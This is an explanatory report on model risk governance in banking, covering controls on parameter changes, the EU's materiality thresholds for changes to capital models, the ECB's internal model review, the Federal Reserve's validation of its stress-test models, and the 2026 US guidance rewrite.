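| Log that the author cannot edit | Shows who changed which number, and when, including any attempt to cover it up | Dates the error to April 2007, but does not reveal it |
| Second approval | Stops the change, if the approver sees the parameters and chooses the tests | Could have caught the error in 2007 |
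| Separate reporting lines | Help reviewers resist a star quant | Give whoever finds an error someone else to tell |

Second approval looks like the strongest control in the table, but it is also the easiest to weaken. Both firms had some form of approval, but Two Sigma's approvers allegedly saw misleading test results, and AXA Rosenberg's committee approved the repair without all of its members knowing what it was for. Approval adds little when the approver sees only what the author chooses to show. Each change request therefore needs a stated reason, including any error it corrects, and test results that the author did not produce.

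Separate reporting lines helped at AXA Rosenberg, but not enough. The London team got an admission partly because it did not work for Rosenberg, yet senior officers who knew by September did not tell the chief executive or clients. Under the SEC's settlement, the research centre's director would therefore report to the chief executive, and employees could report breaches anonymously to a new global compliance committee. The SEC also took no action against a former senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated with the investigation. That may encourage others to speak up, but he had resigned and left the industry by then, so his case does not show that speaking up is safe for someone who wants to stay.

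A firm can automate much of the control over parameters. The system can calculate a fingerprint of a model's program and parameters together, which is a short code that changes if anything in them changes. Before each day's trading, it compares this fingerprint with that of the version the reviewers approved. If b has changed from 0.8 to 0, the fingerprints differ, and the model does not trade until someone other than its author has investigated.

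Many models legitimately get new parameters every week or every night, and a second person cannot approve each change. Reviewers could instead approve the refitting procedure and a permitted range for each parameter. The program would write the new values, and a person would have to approve any value typed in by hand or outside its range. Reviewers would need to set the ranges carefully, because a quant who knows them could still move fourteen models to the limits of those ranges.

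## How European supervisors sort model changes by size

In the European Union, a bank that changes certain models must tell its supervisor, and it needs permission before making the largest changes. Insiders at Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg, by contrast, could decide how much to tell anyone about a change or an error. The EU also has a numerical test for which changes are large, whereas the US agencies never defined a material change.

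### Models that set a bank's capital

An EU bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets. By default, the rules fix the weight for each kind of loan. With its supervisor's permission, a bank can instead calculate the weights from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. The EU calls this the internal ratings-based approach.

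The bank feeds its estimates into a formula set by law. For a home loan the formula is

risk weight = 12.5 × L × [ N( (G(p) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) ÷ √0.85 ) − p ]

where p is the estimated chance of default within a year and L is the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults. N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and G is the inverse of N. The formula estimates the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, and then subtracts the ordinary expected loss. Multiplying by 12.5 converts capital into risk-weighted assets, because the basic minimum is 8% and 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5.

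Suppose a bank estimates that 1.0% of its home loans will default within a year (p) and that it will lose 20% of the amount owed on those that do (L). The risk weight is then about 25%. If the bank lowers p to 0.8%, the risk weight falls to about 21.6%. On €40 billion of home loans, that cuts risk-weighted assets from about €10 billion to €8.6 billion. A bank that must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets then needs €140 million less capital, although none of its borrowers has become safer. Because a bank always has this reason to prefer low estimates, the EU asks supervisors to look at the changes that produce them.

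### Permission, advance notice and notice afterwards

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets the thresholds and, unlike the US guidance, is binding law. The bank calculates how much the change would reduce risk-weighted assets for credit risk. It runs the old and new versions on the same loans as of the same date, so that the result reflects only the change in the model. If an exact calculation isn't feasible, the bank can use a representative sample.

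| Fall in risk-weighted assets | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| At least 15% of the assets the model covers, or 1.5% of the whole banking group's | Get the supervisor's permission first |
| At least 5% of the assets the model covers, but below both limits above | Notify the supervisor at least two months in advance |
| Anything smaller, or a rise | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

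Some kinds of change need permission whatever their numerical effect. The Commission's list includes a new definition of default, a new basic method of estimating default, and a change in validation methods that alters the bank's judgement of its models. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the stricter class.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in total. None of the changes below is on the Commission's list.

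| Model changed | Risk-weighted assets before and after | Share of the model's assets | Share of the bank's assets | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans, p lowered to 0.8% | €10.0bn → €8.6bn | −14% | −1.4% | Advance notice |
| Home loans, larger cut | €10.0bn → €8.4bn | −16% | −1.6% | Permission |
| Large companies | €40.0bn → €38.4bn | −4% | −1.6% | Permission |
| Boat loans | €0.5bn → €0.4bn | −20% | −0.1% | Permission |
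| Small firms | €5.0bn → €4.9bn | −2% | −0.1% | Notice afterwards |
| Home loans, estimates raised | €10.0bn → €13.0bn | +30% | +3.0% | Notice afterwards |

The bank needs permission for a 4% cut in the large-company model's assets because that model covers so much of its lending. The boat-loan model hardly affects the bank's total, but a cut of a fifth in any model's assets is unusual enough that the supervisor wants to see it.

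The home-loan change in the top row stays just under the limit. If the quants had estimated the chance of default at 0.78% instead of 0.80%, the fall would have been 15.4% and the bank would have needed permission. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimate, because even with 200,000 independent loans, chance alone would typically move a default rate by about 0.02 percentage points. A bank could therefore choose the more convenient figure and defend it.

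The test still has two strengths. It depends on a change's effect rather than the amount of code edited, so a one-character correction that halved required capital would cross the threshold. It also uses a single figure that the supervisor already cares about, and an AI developer's training changes have no equivalent. But the test measures the fall in required capital, and a model can be badly wrong without reducing it. A faulty change that raised risk estimates for good borrowers and lowered them for bad ones might leave the total unchanged.

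A bank can also apply an unchanged model to new customers. The Commission treated this as an extension of the model, which generally needs permission when it covers a new type of borrower or product. The bank in the earlier example would probably not have needed permission under this rule when it started taking customers from a price-comparison website, because it still made the loans itself and they were the same kind of personal loan. European supervisors, like the bank's own validators, would have had to find out about those customers some other way.

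### Splitting one change into several

Suppose the bank wants to cut the home-loan model's risk-weighted assets by 22%. A single change of that size needs permission. The quants could instead make five changes in a row, each cutting the assets by 4.9%, which is below the 5% threshold for advance notice. Together, the changes would leave 0.951⁵, or about 78%, of the original amount. The supervisor might not learn of them until the bank's yearly notice, after risk-weighted assets had fallen by €2.2 billion.

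In 2014 the European Commission banned banks from splitting one material change into several of lower materiality. It did not explain when several modifications count as one change, so a bank could argue that its modifications were separate improvements.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the agency that drafts the technical detail of EU banking rules, tried to close the gap in March 2026. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) requires a bank to add together modifications of the same kind to the same model, and modifications of different kinds that it makes at the same time. For example, if a bank changes how it counts the money it recovers from collateral, first for some types of collateral and later for others, it must treat this as one change and test the combined effect against the thresholds.

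Banks objected that they could not foresee every change that supervisors might later require, and that an improvement ready for use should not have to wait for others. The EBA made an exception for changes that take more than a year to introduce. A bank can split such a change and test each part separately if splitting makes the work more efficient and the bank notifies the supervisor of its plan. A cut of 22% could again pass in small steps, but the supervisor would have the plan and could object to it.

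Banks can make large changes without approval in other ways. Unrelated modifications made in different months do not count together, however much the model changes in total. Bundling modifications can also hide a large cut in a model's risk-weighted assets. If one modification lowers them by 20% and another, made at the same time, raises them by 10%, the net fall is 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88) and the bank needs only to give notice. The EBA therefore wants banks to report the effect of each part of a bundle.

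The EBA also does not add up the effects of one change on several models. A bank with ten models, each covering €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, could adopt a new method that cuts each model's total by 10%. Each cut would be 10% of the model's assets and 1% of the bank's, so none would need permission because of its size, but the bank's total would fall by 10%. The EBA chose this approach mainly to reduce the burden on banks, since the same change may be large for one model and trivial for another. A stricter rule could compare each version with the last one the supervisor approved, rather than the previous one, and set a separate limit for the bank's total. Small changes of any kind would then count together.

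### What the ECB found in approved models

These rules assume that a model was sound when the supervisor approved it. In 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, began checking whether this was true. Outsiders had complained since the financial crisis that banks' models were opaque and gave different capital figures for similar risks. The ECB wanted the models' results to differ only when the underlying risks did.

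Supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019, according to an ECB newsletter article (2021). The ECB's final report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), records more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. The investigators graded each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact) and put about 30% in the top two grades.

| What the investigators examined | Investigations with at least one finding graded F3 or F4 |
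|---|---|
| Default estimates, loans to households and small firms | 67% |
| Loss estimates, loans to households and small firms | 95% |
| Default and loss estimates, loans to larger companies and banks | 96% |
| Value-at-risk methods | About 60% |
| Validation and governance of models for losses on derivatives when the other party defaults | 60% |

Some of these weaknesses arose because large companies seldom default, which leaves banks with few cases of their own to learn from. The ECB found that some banks had based their loss estimates on data that did not represent their borrowers. But banks could also have organised some of their controls better. In the part of the review that covered general practices, most findings concerned the organisation and work of internal validation, the order in which banks introduced their models, and the management of model changes.

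The ECB followed up with 253 supervisory decisions, some still in preparation when it published the report. About three-quarters contained at least one limitation, such as a ban on using a model for some loans or a required increase in its estimates. The ECB expected these limitations and the model changes it approved during the review to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. This would lower the average bank's ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets by 0.71 percentage points, for example from 14% to about 13.3%, without the bank losing any money. The median bank's ratio would fall by 0.51 percentage points.

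That is a large correction to models that supervisors had already approved, but it doesn't show that anyone lowered an estimate on purpose, because the review measured compliance with the rules. The ECB selected the most important credit models rather than a random sample, and it conceded that some findings arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or had given banks too little guidance. It also concluded that banks could keep using their models, subject to the limitations.

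### Do approved models stay honest?

Two groups of economists looked for evidence of bias in banks' estimates. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks after Germany introduced the internal ratings-based approach in 2007. Banks moved their loans onto their own models in stages, so the economists could compare loans that had moved with loans that had not, including loans to the same firms.

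They found that the banks' models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a model predicts that 2% of firms will default and 2.5% to 3% do, the actual rate is a quarter to a half higher than predicted. Loans made under the model-based system had higher default and loss rates than other loans, but lower risk weights.

The financial crisis might explain some of the underprediction, since models fitted to calmer years would have missed it. But the economists also found that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based system. If the lending officers had believed the low estimates, they would have had little reason to charge more. This suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures that set their capital. The evidence of bias is strong, though it comes from one country during an unusual period.

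*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), by Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares different banks' estimates of the same borrower's chance of default. Large US companies often borrow from a group of banks that share one loan, and each bank makes its own estimate. Since the borrower is the same, any difference between the estimates must come from the banks.

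Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the gap could reach 1 percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to 33%, for example from 9% to about 12%. The gap was wider for large, risky and opaque loans, where a lower estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. The weaker banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, so they seem to have been less informative as well as too low.

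A comparison like this can show that banks disagree but not which of them is right, and the link with low capital does not prove intent. Banks can reply that their estimates differ because their lending histories differ. A bank that has lent to shipping companies for thirty years has seen different defaults from one that started last year, so their validators might reasonably approve different figures. This explains why two banks disagree about a borrower, but is less convincing as an explanation of why the bank with less capital so often has the lower estimate.

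Both studies show that a supervisor's approval did not remove the incentive, but neither tested whether model changes introduced the bias or whether better validation would have removed it. Supervisors could routinely repeat Plosser and Santos's comparison, because they can collect several banks' estimates for the same borrower and ask the bank with the lowest figure to justify it. A bank's own validators usually can't make this comparison because they see only their own bank's estimates.

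### The queue for approval

In a consultation that ended in March 2025, banks complained to the EBA mainly about delay. They said the ECB had sometimes taken several years to approve a material change, and that they had to keep using the old model in the meantime, even when the new one corrected a known defect. Some asked that notice, rather than approval, be enough for corrections a supervisor had ordered. The EBA refused, saying its rules apply whatever the cause of a change.

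Banks also worried about machine-learning models, which they might want to refit often. The EBA answered that credit risk does not normally change quickly, so frequent refitting should be rare, and a bank that does it should examine why. A bank that refits a model to add the latest year of data generally only has to notify its supervisor afterwards, but it must give notice in advance if it adds older years or removes some.

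The complaint about delay was justified. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and more than 90% of them followed requests from banks to approve a new model or a material change (ECB, 2026). This left its inspectors little time to look for problems that banks had not reported.

The EBA therefore proposed to keep the numerical thresholds and shorten the list of changes that always need permission. It calculated that about 70% of the changes classed as material in the previous three years would not have been if only the thresholds had applied. These changes had needed permission because of their type, and did not cut capital requirements by enough to cross a threshold.

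The EBA thought dropping the list altogether would go too far. A new way of ranking borrowers may have little effect on capital today but a large one in a recession, so the EBA kept fundamental redesigns on the list, such as replacing a simple formula with a neural network. It also kept large changes to the definition of default, and asked banks to measure these by dividing the number of loans whose status changes by the number of defaults before the change. If a new definition moves 400 loans into default where there were 7,600, the ratio is 5.3%. Each bank sets its own threshold for this ratio, which leaves it some of the discretion that the US guidance gave to banks. But someone independent within the bank has to review how each change is classified, so the model's owner no longer decides alone.

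The EBA also relaxed its treatment of changes to validation. A bank that removes an important test or lowers its pass mark would give two months' notice instead of seeking permission, and a bank that makes its tests stricter would report the change afterwards. This removes a reason for banks to put off improving their tests.

The Commission has to endorse the draft before it becomes law. In June 2026, the EBA's web page *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions* listed the standards as a final draft that the EBA had submitted. In July, the EU's legal database still showed the 2014 regulation, as amended in 2015, as the current version. Market-risk models have a separate regulation, which has been in force since 3 November 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025).

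From 1 October 2026, under a revised ECB procedure, a bank can start using a materially changed credit model soon after submitting a complete application, if its internal control function credibly confirms that the model complies with the rules. Until the ECB has inspected the model on site, the new risk weights cannot fall below 98% of the old ones. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still make the bank wait for the inspection before using the model.

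The floor is a sensible compensating control because it lets a bank repair a faulty model quickly but gain little if the repair lowers its capital requirement. If the home-loan model's risk-weighted assets would drop from €10 billion to €8.4 billion, the bank can count only €200 million of the reduction until the ECB has reviewed the change. JPMorgan's traders would have gained much less from their new model if the bank had put a similar floor under its value-at-risk.

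The floor also gives banks more reason to stay under the threshold, because it applies only to changes that need permission. A bank that cuts the same model's assets by 14% gives two months' notice and, unless the supervisor objects, gets the whole €1.4 billion reduction. A 16% cut would give it only €200 million at first. At a 10% capital requirement, the smaller change frees €140 million of capital, while the larger one initially frees €20 million. Supervisors will need to watch for changes just under 15%, and the ban on splitting a change into smaller ones matters more.

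The British approach covers more models than the EU's and uses fewer numerical thresholds. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority set out five principles in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models for capital, and cover identifying and grading models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm from weak models. The principles apply to all of these banks' models, so a pricing or fraud-detection model that never affects capital, and therefore falls outside the EU thresholds, still needs a risk grade and independent validation. The regulator also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the framework, so supervisors have someone to question when a change goes wrong.

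## How the Federal Reserve checks its own stress-test models

Every year the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much the largest US banks would lose in a severe recession, and the estimates affect how much capital those banks must hold. Economists and other specialists keep revising the models up to a fixed date, so their work looks more like a research laboratory's than a lending department's. A separate group of Federal Reserve staff validates the models, and auditors have publicly reported twice on how well the validation worked.

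### The test and the people who run it

The first stress test took place in 2009, during the financial crisis. Ten of the 19 banks tested had to raise a combined $75 billion of new capital. Congress made the test annual in 2010, and it now applies to banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve writes an economic scenario with high unemployment and falling house prices, and its models project each bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters.

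Suppose a bank has $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. In the stress-test scenario it earns $25 billion and loses $65 billion, which leaves $80 billion of capital. If its risk-weighted assets don't change, the ratio falls to 8%. At first, the Federal Reserve could block a bank's dividends if the ratio fell too low. Since 2020 it has instead required banks to hold extra capital, called a stress capital buffer, which depends mainly on how far the ratio falls. An error in the models can therefore make a bank hold billions of dollars more capital than it needs, or leave it with too little.

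The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 2016 report, *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals*, counted 11 modelling teams at the Federal Reserve, one of which had 22 models just for parts of banks' revenue. A group of senior managers, the Model Oversight Group, supervised the teams. The validators belonged to a separate unit, but both groups answered to the director of banking supervision, who could decide to use a model that the validators had not approved.

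That director needed the results on time, so he had a reason to accept an imperfect model. In 2015 the Federal Reserve set up a committee to discuss disagreements and advise him. That committee was a weaker check than the one in the OCC's example, where the committee votes on disputes and the shared manager abstains.

### Eighty-five part-time validators

The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) is an independent auditor inside the institution. For *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015), OIG staff read a sample of validation reports, interviewed ten reviewers and compared what they found with SR 11-7, guidance written for banks that the director of supervision also expected his own staff to meet.

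For the 2014–15 test, the validation unit borrowed about 85 people from other jobs across the Federal Reserve. They had about eight weeks to review the models and three more to check the developers' responses to the most serious findings. The unit already knew that relying on temporary staff was a problem. In March 2014 it had compared itself with large banks, which generally had full-time validators working all year. In December it reported fundamental weaknesses in how the Federal Reserve governed its models, and noted that examiners who found similar faults at a bank would typically have issued a matter requiring attention. By then the director had approved a permanent team, led from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

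The Federal Reserve OIG supported the move to a permanent team but warned that it would not solve every problem. Very few people understood some of the models, and one reviewer said that a colleague with the right experience was about to retire. The unit kept no list of who had which skills. It rated its reviewers but did not formally share the ratings with them or their regular managers. One reviewer whose rating called for feedback got none and returned the following year.

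A smaller permanent team would also find it harder to give models fresh scrutiny. Many reviewers had checked the same model in consecutive years, and six of the ten stressed the need for new reviewers. Moving people between models helps, but if only three people understand a model, rotation may replace an expert with someone who misses more.

Nine of the ten reviewers interviewed described some obstacle to their work, such as late access to data or poor documentation, but only three had mentioned any in their reports. One team skipped a vendor's model, which it trusted because the model was widely used, and did not record that decision. The ten were hand-picked from 85 reviewers, so their interviews can't establish how common such omissions were. The report template had no section for limits on the validation itself, but this was easy to fix, and the unit had added one by August 2015.

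### Changes made after the validators had left

Some of the most serious problems came from the timing of reviews. Developers could change a model after the review period ended, with the Model Oversight Group's approval, but by then the reviewers had gone back to their usual jobs. Several reviewers told the Federal Reserve OIG that they could not check such changes before the Federal Reserve used the model, and some had not known about them. The oversight group sent reviewers a log of late changes only after the models were in use.

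The developers often had good reasons for making late changes. Some of these changes repaired defects that the validators had found, so validation could lead to new code that nobody independent had checked. The validation unit concluded that models with substantial late changes carried a significantly higher risk of error because there was too little time for testing, though the published account does not include a count of the errors.

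GAO reported that when the models for the 2015 test went into production, 24 high-risk findings were still open or had led to changes that were not yet validated. Another 71 findings, rated lower-risk, had gone unaddressed for at least a year. With the director's approval, the oversight group could postpone even a top-rated repair if data was lacking, the repair needed a redesign or other work took priority. Postponing a repair may be safer than rushing it, but the people who granted the delay were also responsible for delivering the results.

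The Federal Reserve had one good control for larger model changes, a two-year development cycle. A team built and tested a new version while the old one produced that year's results, and the new version took over only after review and approval. With some exceptions, developers could not propose a new model and use it in the same year. This kept research separate from the annual deadline, but it meant using an older model for another year.

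The Federal Reserve OIG found no formal process for deciding which smaller late changes were material. The agencies' guidance to banks had the same gap. The OIG recommended that the Federal Reserve create such a process and have the permanent staff validate every material late change, though they would have no time to validate a change made the day before production.

### Many models and one final number

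The validators reviewed the models one at a time, but a bank's result depends on all of them together. GAO found that the Federal Reserve had never measured the uncertainty of the final capital ratios. Federal Reserve staff replied that testing each model was enough because the models' effects largely add up. They also doubted that a full analysis would be worth the effort.

The bank in the example shows the problem. One of the Federal Reserve's models projects how much banks will lend, and almost all the others use its output directly or indirectly. Suppose it overstates lending, which raises the bank's risk-weighted assets by 5% and its losses by $3 billion. (Extra loans would also bring in some interest, ignored here.)

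| What the calculation includes | Capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 80 ÷ 1,000 | 8.00% |
| Extra losses only | 77 ÷ 1,000 | 7.70% |
| Extra losses and extra assets | 77 ÷ 1,050 | 7.33% |

To compare models, the Federal Reserve divided a model's output by the bank's risk-weighted assets before the stress. That method would show a fall of 0.30 percentage points when the true fall is 0.67. The separate effects of losses and assets nearly add up to the total fall here, so the staff were roughly right about the arithmetic, but they had measured only one of the two effects.

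Errors matter more when models share them. Suppose five models each have a typical error of $6 billion. If the errors are unrelated, the typical combined error is 6 × √5, or about $13 billion, which is 1.3 percentage points of this bank's ratio. If all five models are wrong in the same direction because they rely on the same lending forecast, the combined error is $30 billion, or 3 points. Validators who examine each model separately can't tell which figure is closer.

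In 2014 the validators recommended testing how the lending model's assumptions affected the final ratios. The modelling team had still not done so by July 2016. Staff said this was because the assumptions implemented a policy decision by the Model Oversight Group, which is a poor reason not to test them.

The Federal Reserve had also set no limit on acceptable error. One team judged a gap of 0.1 percentage points between predicted and actual default rates to be small, although the default rate was only about 0.8%, so the gap was about an eighth of the rate.

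### How the recommendations closed

At the end of July 2016, all eight of the inspector general's recommendations were formally open, although the auditors had already judged the one on the report template satisfied. Federal Reserve OIG (2018) reported that 27 of the 29 public recommendations it made to the Board in 2015, which included these eight, had closed by September 2018, so at least six of the eight had closed by then.

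GAO made five recommendations about model risk, and GAO later tracked the responses:

| Recommendation in November 2016 | Response |
|---|---|
| Apply modelling principles to the whole system | Federal Reserve amended its principles and policies from 2017; closed as implemented |
| Document how the models interact | Documentation finished in 2019; closed as implemented |
| Test the uncertainty of the final ratios | Three projects finished and a fourth well advanced by January 2021; closed as implemented |
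| Tell the Board of Governors about that uncertainty | Procedures finalised in March 2024; closed as implemented |
| Set tolerance levels for risk and uncertainty | Incomplete in March 2020 |

The last entry comes from GAO (2020). The Federal Reserve took more than seven years to finish the procedures for telling the Board how uncertain the models' estimates were, while the Board continued to use those estimates to set capital requirements. "Implemented" means only that the auditors accepted the new process. It doesn't show whether the models became more accurate.

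### The argument over secrecy

Until recently, the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms but did not publish enough for an outsider to reproduce the results. Bank officials told GAO that they could not explain why their own tests gave different results from the Fed's or work out what had caused a poor result. Several said that banks might hold extra capital to be safe.

Federal Reserve staff replied that banks would use the details to game the test. Suppose a published model predicts losses of 4% on car loans to borrowers with credit scores above 700 and 9% on other car loans, and ignores the length of the loan. A bank could sell $10 billion of lower-scoring borrowers' loans and buy $10 billion of eight-year loans made to borrowers who score 705. Its predicted losses would fall by $500 million, but the bank would be no safer if the long loans also lost 9%.

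The staff also feared that banks would copy the official model and stop developing models suited to their own business, which would leave all the banks with the same blind spots. Some of the bank officials accepted these arguments.

Federal Reserve (2017) proposed fuller disclosure of the stress-test models, arguing that comments from the public, including academics, could improve them. The Federal Reserve did not publish the models in full until after banking groups sued in December 2024. The groups complained that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

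### Publishing the models and taking comments

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the models' equations, variables and assumptions, with the reasons for them, and proposed to ask for comments each year on the scenarios and on any material model change. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Federal Reserve would answer substantive comments before making such a change. To leave time for comments and responses, the proposal would move the date of the bank balance sheets used in the test from 31 December to 30 September, making the data three months older.

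In December the Federal Reserve also released the total 2025 results under both the existing and the proposed models, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025). This was a useful parallel run, though large changes for individual banks can cancel out in the totals.

The Federal Reserve kept the old methods for the 2026 test and froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027. Mondo Visione's *Federal Reserve Board finalizes hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test* (2026) reproduced Bowman's explanation that waiting would let the Board correct any deficiencies that the comments revealed. The freeze acted as a compensating control by preventing a model still under review from changing any bank's requirement. But it also meant that a bank that became riskier in the meantime did not have to hold a larger buffer.

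The Board adopted the final rules, which largely followed the proposals, by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules set the models for the 2027 test and require the Board to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. The Board will also average each bank's last two results, starting in 2028 so that the average includes only results from models that have been through public comment.

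The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Averaging results over two years could do that even if the models are no better. The yearly change in a two-year average is half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago, so if a bank's results vary randomly around a steady level, the typical swing halves. Averaging also slows the response to real changes in risk. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from 4 points to 6, the average rises only to 5 in the first year.

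Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. He was also concerned that the test would lose credibility, according to a Brazilian news report by TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. Banking associations welcomed the changes. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thought the test had become too hollow to set capital requirements, according to 鲍's Chinese report on the vote, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Appel wanted supervisors to use it more flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

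### What outsiders could see that validators could not

The auditors found few technical faults that the validators had missed. The validators had already criticised their own staffing, the late changes and the lending model's untested assumptions. But their governance review was not public, and the people who received their findings could postpone fixing the problems. The auditors published the problems with recommendations and followed up for years. They also raised questions that a reviewer of a single model was unlikely to ask, such as how large the models' combined uncertainty was and whether reviewers recorded what they could not check.

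In American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes*, an adviser at the accounting firm PwC called GAO's recommendations "tweaks" in a direction the Federal Reserve was already taking. That description fits the permanent validation team, which was the Federal Reserve's own idea. It fits the uncertainty analysis less well, because Federal Reserve staff had called that analysis unnecessary before GAO insisted on it.

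Public comment brings in more expertise than either audit did, because the banks know their own loans and employ many quants. But the banks have a stake in the results and, like the model users the agencies were wary of in 2011, have little reason to report a model that makes them look safer than they are. Academics don't have that bias, though few will spend weeks unpaid on a model of credit-card balances. It isn't yet clear whether comments improve the models. The Federal Reserve changed the 2026 scenarios after comments and newer data, but the final versions were substantially similar to the drafts.

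Publishing the models may also make them easier to game, especially because the comment process slows every material change. A bank can profit more from tailoring its portfolio to a model if it knows the model will stay the same for a year or more. The Federal Reserve could keep an unpublished benchmark model and compare its results with the official ones. If banks' predicted losses fell under the published model but not under the benchmark, its staff could investigate whether banks were gaming the published model.

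## Where validation became paperwork, and the 2026 rewrite

The Federal Reserve's stress-test models can change a bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars, so a team of validators is easy to justify. But banks applied much the same process to simple tools and minor models, and critics complained that some of the work had become box-ticking. In April 2026 the US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter, looser text.

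### Alerts for money laundering

US law requires banks to watch for customers who may be laundering money and to report suspicious activity. Many banks use software that checks transactions against rules. A typical rule flags any customer who deposits more than a set amount of cash, called a threshold, in a week. Investigators review the alerts, close most of them and report the rest to the government. Staff have to adjust the threshold as customers and criminals change their habits.

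Suppose a bank's rule flags customers whose cash deposits reach $8,000 in seven days. (These figures are invented.) The rule produces 5,000 alerts a month, and 100 of them lead to a report. At half an hour each, the alerts take 2,500 hours, or the work of about 16 people. An analyst finds that only 3 of the 1,500 alerts between $8,000 and $9,000 led to a report. Raising the threshold to $9,000 would free nearly five people to work on better leads, but the bank would miss about three reports a month.

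Meanwhile a gang starts to deposit $7,500 a week into each of 40 new accounts, just under the threshold. To decide whether new accounts need a lower threshold, the analyst spends about a week reviewing 300 new customers just below the current one and finds 6 who should be reported. That is 2%, the same rate as for the alerts the bank already investigates, so the lower threshold is worth having.

If the bank treats the software as a model and every threshold as part of it, the change may also need a written justification, a second test by a validator, a committee vote and a release date. If this takes four months, the gang moves about $5 million through the accounts in the meantime (40 × $7,500 × 17 weeks). Analysts who have to go through the same process for every small adjustment will also tend to save them up, so thresholds go out of date.

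Thresholds still need some control. An analyst who types 80,000 instead of 8,000 effectively switches the rule off, and a corrupt employee could do the same on purpose. A threshold is a parameter, like the numbers that Jian Wu allegedly altered at Two Sigma, so the bank should log every change and have a second person check it, which could take an hour.

The consulting firm K2 Integrity (2021) reported that banks had put their anti-money-laundering systems through costly validation because they believed examiners expected it. Banks also disputed whether screening tools, which compare customers' names with sanctions lists, were models. Anti-money-laundering rules already required independent testing of a bank's controls, so a bank that also classed the software as a model could have two sets of people testing it, at extra cost.

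In April 2021 the agencies tried to clear this up with a joint statement. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), applied the statement to every Federal Reserve-supervised institution subject to the money-laundering law. The agencies did not require any particular framework for managing model risk in these systems. They also did not require duplicate processes or duplicate independent testing, according to a law firm alert by Santangelo, Goldstein and colleagues, *Federal Banking Regulators Update Guidance on Model Risk*. The accounting firm RSM reported in *Interagency statement on model risk management for bank systems* (2021) that there was no set definition of which systems counted as models.

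Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, a legal commentary, doubted that the statement would change much. The law requires a bank's anti-money-laundering controls to be reasonably designed, and a regulator could easily decide that software nobody had tested or validated did not meet that standard. A cautious compliance officer would therefore have had little reason to cut back on validation.

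The agencies also asked banks how well the model guidance suited this work, with comments due by 11 June (OCC, 2021). Several trade groups replied, including the Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents the largest banks, and the American Bankers Association (2021). Another, CBA, commended the agencies for the statement and for asking whether the existing principles effectively governed what it called banks' "unique models" for this purpose. These groups' members would save money if they had to do less validation, but they are also best placed to see the delays.

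### Yearly validation at small banks

The 2011 guidance called for a brief yearly review of each model, but some people misread this as a requirement to validate every model every year, which created difficulty for small banks.

The difference matters a great deal to a bank with few staff. Suppose it has 12 models, most of them bought from vendors. If a full validation takes one person four weeks, validating every model each year takes 48 weeks, which is a full-time job. Reviewing each model for half a day takes six days a year. Few small banks have someone with the right skills to spare, so many would have to pay consultants to revalidate software whose code the vendor will not show them.

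In 2025 the OCC corrected the misreading. According to its 2026 account, its bulletin told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models annually. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reported that examiners would no longer criticise a community bank solely for how often it validated its models, provided the frequency suited its risks. The OCC presented this as the start of a wider review for banks of all sizes.

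From 1 February 2026, the OCC also simplified its money-laundering examinations of banks with up to $30 billion in assets. Examiners could rely more on a bank's own independent testing if that testing was satisfactory, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*.

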